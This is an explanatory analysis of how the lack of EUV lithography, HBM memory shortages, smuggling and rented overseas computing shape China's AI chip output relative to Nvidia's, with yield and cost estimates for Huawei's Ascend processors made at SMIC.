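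The simplest way around this limit is to print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, coat it again and print the missing lines in between. The second exposure has to land halfway between the first lines. If it is 3 nanometres off, gaps that should be 20 nanometres wide will alternate between 17 and 23, and the chip may fail. This is why the Dutch and US rules classify immersion scanners by overlay, a measure of how accurately they align one exposure with another.

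Self-aligned patterning depends less on overlay. The factory prints lines at twice the final spacing, deposits a thin film on both sides of each line, and removes the original, which leaves two thin lines in its place. Repeating the process gives four lines for each original. The method produces only regular parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into circuits.

SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Each chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen critical layers need two to four exposures each. TSMC also made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, in 2018, so an experienced manufacturer can make repeated exposures work well.

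SMIC calls its main 7-nanometre-class process N+2 and a denser successor N+3. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its newest processors, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade, because each step beyond that would need more complicated multi-patterning.

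### What the extra exposures cost

A factory pays for every chip on a wafer but can sell only the ones that work:

cost per good chip = cost of the processed wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

Huawei's newest AI processor, the Ascend 950, contains two silicon dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits about 140 such dies. Suppose that with EUV the wafer costs $10,000 and 70 percent of the dies work. Without EUV, 12 critical layers need three exposures each instead of one, adding 24 exposures. The American Enterprise Institute relays a March 2025 projection that SMIC's 5-nanometre process would cost 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, so suppose the wafer costs 45 percent more without EUV.

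The effect on yield depends on what share of dies each extra exposure ruins, including losses from the etching and cleaning that go with it. If each exposure ruins 1 percent, 79 percent (0.99^24) of the dies that would otherwise have worked survive all 24. If each ruins 5 percent, only 29 percent survive.

| | EUV | DUV, 1% lost per extra exposure | DUV, 5% lost per extra exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
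| Wafer cost | $10,000 | $14,500 | $14,500 |
| Yield | 70% | 55% | 20% |
| Good dies per wafer | 98 | 77 | 28 |
| Cost per good die | $102 | $188 | $518 |

A small difference in the loss per exposure has a large effect on cost. TSMC's success with 7-nanometre DUV suggests that the loss depends heavily on a factory's experience and process control, so not all of SMIC's trouble comes from lacking EUV.

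Even the most expensive case would not price Huawei out of the market. Two dies at $518 each cost about $830 more than two at $102 each. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than $37,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version with the faster memory. The extra silicon cost would be about 2 percent of that price.

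The lost output is more serious. At 28 good dies per wafer instead of 98, SMIC has to process 3.5 times as many wafers to make the same number of chips. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that each wafer also takes 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours as it would at TSMC. SMIC therefore needs roughly five to seven times as much scanner time per good chip.

Yield also falls as the die gets larger. If defects are randomly distributed, yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of fatal defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI calculates that a defect rate giving a 70 percent yield on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would give only 12 percent at 800 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, the formula gives 18 percent for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's previous processor, the Ascend 910C, and 35 percent for the 400-square-millimetre dies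 in the 950. Huawei probably made the dies smaller for this reason, giving up some performance.

### What are SMIC's yields?

Several sources put SMIC's yields at about 20 percent, but for different processes or chips. TrendForce estimates about 20 percent for N+3 and its planned successor, N+4, and attributes this to their heavy use of multi-patterning. It considers N+2 more stable and says most Chinese AI chip designers use it for that reason. TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* cites a Bloomberg report of 20 percent for two processors designed by Cambricon, a Beijing company that also depends on SMIC. The American Enterprise Institute's "as low as 20 percent" is for the 5-nanometre process and comes from the same early projection as the institute's cost figure.

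SMIC has published none of these yield figures. The TrendForce estimate matters most for Huawei, because Epoch AI expects SMIC to make both the Ascend 950 and its 2027 successor on N+3. If TrendForce is right, Huawei has put its main AI processor on a process that yields only one usable die in five.

### How many AI chips does China make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI processors in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's are much more powerful, so Epoch AI also converts both totals into equivalents of the H100, a 2022 Nvidia processor, by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by the H100's. On this measure, it estimates 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's output at a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent within Epoch AI's range.

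AI processors usually need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor. Epoch AI calculated its total from the number of processors that each of Huawei's memory supplies could support.

| Processor | Memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
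| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. According to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, no Chinese memory maker was producing HBM in volume by late November, and Huawei does not say where its own comes from. The total of 1.5 million processors could also be an overestimate. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026 as $12 billion, which is only $8,000 per processor, although the average may be low because the 950PR is presumably much cheaper than the 950DT.

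The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar result by a different method. It assumed very high output for Huawei, to see whether quantity could make up for quality. It still found that Huawei would produce only 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It assumed 800,000 processors for 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about that many, so the assumptions were less generous than they seemed.

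Other estimates differ widely because they count different things. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million high-end AI processors in 2026, about 13 percent of the world total. That figure counts weak and strong processors equally and includes Cambricon and other companies as well as Huawei. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026) puts Huawei's output below 1 percent of American-designed output, but counts only the 750,000 950PR chips.

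### How much of the gap comes from lacking EUV?

Nvidia's output of computing power in 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's. It makes 3.9 times as many processors, and each is on average 6.6 times as powerful. EUV affects both numbers, but the clearest measure of its effect is transistor density, where TSMC has about a twofold advantage.

If SMIC could match TSMC's density and everything else stayed the same, Huawei's output would rise to roughly 1.8 million H100 equivalents, about 8 percent of Nvidia's. EUV would probably improve yields too, which might let Huawei go back to 665-square-millimetre dies. That would bring the total to about 2.9 million, or 13 percent of Nvidia's. This estimate is generous, since the 910Cs already have large dies, and faster processors would spend more time waiting for data from the same memory.

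Memory is the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei. Nvidia would have about 73 times as much usable HBM and would get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. EUV explains only part of that 2.7-fold difference, which also reflects Nvidia's designs and its choice of how much memory to put beside each processor.

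The lack of EUV is probably not the main cause of China's memory shortage either. Newer kinds of DRAM use EUV, but the American company Micron made a recent generation of HBM without it. Chinese memory makers are still learning to stack DRAM chips reliably, and since the end of 2024 US controls have restricted sales of foreign HBM to China. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks by then, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026.

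SMIC also appears to have enough capacity to make more Ascend processors than Huawei is expected to produce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, from September 2025, forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that 20,000 would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies a month. The second claim is too optimistic, because 20,000 wafers hold only 2.8 million Ascend 950 dies before defective ones are discarded. But even at a 20 percent yield, they would provide 560,000 good dies a month, enough for 3.4 million processors a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.1 million 950s.

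However, TrendForce describes a capacity crunch at SMIC, and Tom's Hardware writes that Chinese factories can barely keep up with orders. Huawei's competitors and phone chips also need SMIC's advanced wafers, so Huawei may not get 20,000 a month. Still, prices support the view that memory is the bigger problem. China Economic Review, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei raised the price of its 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months because HBM had become expensive. Cambricon and two smaller companies also raised prices.

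By 2028 the lack of EUV will probably limit China's supply of AI chips much more than it does now, unless China's own EUV machine arrives unexpectedly early. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73 times to 11 times as Chinese production grows, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte rises from 2.7 times to about 9 times. Nvidia plans to stack two layers of very dense TSMC silicon in its 2028 processors, which would give them nearly four times the transistor density of Huawei's. SMIC's next process improves on N+3 by only about 20 percent.

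Huawei hopes to get round the density limit by stacking its own dies, but does not plan to do this in AI processors until 2030. Much of the equipment it needs for the first two-layer designs is outside US export controls.

### China's purchases of immersion scanners

The American Enterprise Institute, citing the Center for a New American Security, reports that Chinese entities accounted for 70 percent of ASML's sales of immersion DUV scanners in 2024. ASML sold 129 of these scanners that year, so the institute estimates that about 90 went to China, for a total of $5 billion to $7 billion.

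Findings from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party support at least the general picture. The committee collected sales data from ASML and four other equipment makers, and found that ASML sold most of its immersion scanners to China in 2024. The five companies' combined sales to China reached $38 billion, 66 percent more than in 2022. But 2024 was unusual because Chinese factories were buying ahead of tighter controls, and China's share of ASML's revenue has fallen since.

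These scanners could process more wafers of advanced chips than SMIC does. An immersion scanner running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour would complete 2.4 million exposures a year. If 90 scanners ran at half that rate and each wafer needed 100 immersion exposures, they could process about 1.1 million wafers a year, compared with SMIC's forecast advanced capacity of 720,000 for 2026. China also has several hundred older immersion scanners. Most of the fleet prints simpler chips, but Chinese companies could switch some of it to AI processors if they had enough memory and other equipment.

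Stopping new sales would therefore do little to reduce China's output of AI chips in the next year or two. Restricting maintenance and spare parts would work faster. The American Enterprise Institute says the scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site.

Many of the scanners also need spare parts from San Diego for their light sources, which gives the US government some influence over the AI chips China makes today. It can already refuse these parts to SMIC, which is on the Entity List. But the House committee found that Commerce adopted a permissive policy towards SMIC and kept granting licences for equipment. It is unclear whether those licences covered light-source parts, or how many Chinese scanners use Japanese light sources instead.

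### Buying Nvidia processors legally

TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 with EUV, so a Chinese company that buys one gets the benefit of EUV without owning a scanner. In 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and the US government took 25 percent of the proceeds.

Few of Nvidia's H200 processors reached China at first. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Washington had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible. The Chinese government was the main obstacle. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that the government would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's.

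*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200 deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 of the chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation processors to China in its third quarter. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 processors. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so these sales would add about 80,000 H100 equivalents, more than a third of Huawei's average quarterly output.

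On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping AI chips to China and had left further sales out of its forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Chinese buyers therefore can't get these chips from Nvidia for now, but the company made this decision itself and could resume sales if both governments allowed it.

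### Smuggling and front companies

Smuggled processors are hard to count because both sellers and buyers hide them. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports suspicions that Megaspeed diverted advanced Nvidia processors to China. The Singapore-based company rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that smuggled HBM would be enough for about 150,000 of Huawei's processors in 2025 and 80,000 in 2026. It looked for unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and treated the excess as smuggled HBM. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, since a distributor's revenue can rise for many other reasons.

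Huawei obtained more from TSMC itself. In 2024 it bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese company that concealed Huawei's involvement, according to Epoch AI. At an assumed $10,000 each, that would be 50,000 wafers. If each wafer held about 80 of the 910C's large dies and 70 percent of the dies worked, Huawei would have 2.8 million good dies, enough for 1.4 million processors.

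That is a large number compared with the 800,000 processors Huawei made in 2025, and the American Enterprise Institute says most of that year's shipments used TSMC's dies. The EUV restriction could not have prevented Huawei from buying these dies, and TSMC may not have used EUV to make them, since its original 7-nanometre process did not need it. The purchases also make Huawei's 2025 output a poor guide to what SMIC can do. According to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Huawei's production plans for 2025 and 2026 included dies it already had in stock.

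US rules now treat an advanced chip from an unapproved designer as a restricted AI processor unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. In November 2026 the Commerce Department reduced the ways a manufacturer can do so, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. These rules should make another purchase on the scale of Sophgo's harder to arrange.

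### Renting computing power abroad

A Chinese company can also train its models in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore, using Nvidia processors that never enter China. Until recently, this was often legal because US controls applied to shipping the processors, not to using them over the internet. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, which the US does not allow in China. Export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens said the training may have taken place abroad.

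The new US rule, in force since 19 November, targets this practice. It requires a licence for advanced processors in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also requires a licence to send such processors to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the rental route. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 processor at about $40,000, so $44 billion would buy about 1.1 million of them. Each has 6.75 times the peak speed of an Ascend 950 for the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. Together they would match the peak speed of about 7.4 million Ascend 950s, around five times the number of processors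 Huawei makes in 2026.

The true figure is probably much lower. Nvidia's revenue also includes networking equipment, and some of the lost sales would have gone to data centres with few Chinese customers. But even a fifth of that amount would match Huawei's entire output. Renting has probably added more to China's computing power than SMIC's access to EUV would have in the short term, though the new rule may now end much of this renting.

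### Is EUV the most important control?

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in 2025 that restricting EUV sales was "the single most important export control that we have" on semiconductors. Gill (2025), in *Trump Aide David Sacks Warns Against Loosening ASML Export Curbs*, reported that Sacks was responding to a new request from China that the Netherlands relax its rules.

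The best argument for his view is that the restriction's effect lasts and grows. Huawei can stockpile memory or rent a data centre abroad, but neither makes SMIC's transistors smaller. Each new generation at TSMC also widens the gap in performance per chip. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes SMIC's failure to get past 7 nanometres to the controls on equipment.

The American Enterprise Institute and the House committee agree that keeping EUV out of China has worked, but argue that it isn't enough. They want to bar sales of older immersion scanners to the whole country rather than to particular buyers, who can use new companies to evade the restrictions. The institute also wants allies to stop servicing the scanners already in China, and the committee wants controls on components.

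Sacks is probably right about the long term. His critics are right that blocking EUV is not enough in 2026, but restricting immersion scanners would also have little immediate effect, because memory is scarcer than scanner time. The HBM controls and the rule on rented computing address larger sources of supply. The case for restricting DUV becomes stronger as China makes more memory, since SMIC could then use more of its scanners for AI processors.

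### Why allow the chips but restrict the machines?

The Dutch had an obvious objection to the proposed American restrictions on ASML. Washington was letting Nvidia sell China H200 processors, which are made with EUV, and taking a quarter of the money, while asking ASML to give up sales of older machines that could not make chips as good. Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that Dutch trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all.

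The American reply is that equipment matters more because it determines what China can make for itself. The Foundation for American Innovation calls it the most relevant chokepoint, since China can't yet produce these tools at scale. Washington can also block processor sales at any time, whereas a scanner keeps working for years after it is sold. In April, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, urged the administration to act before ASML began shipping more DUV scanners to China in the autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026).

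By a rough estimate, one immersion scanner running at half its maximum rate, with 100 exposures per wafer, could handle 12,000 wafers a year. At 28 good dies per wafer, that is enough for 168,000 Ascend 950s, or about 84,000 H100 equivalents. Each year, a single scanner could therefore do the lithography for about as much computing power as Nvidia's licensed sales supplied in a quarter.

But each H200 comes with its own HBM, so it adds to China's supply of AI processors immediately, while another scanner adds little as long as memory is short. The Dutch objection was therefore strong in the summer of 2026, when Washington was widening the licences. It is weaker now that Nvidia has stopped shipping, and some members of Congress want the power to review AI chip licences as well as tighter limits on the machines.
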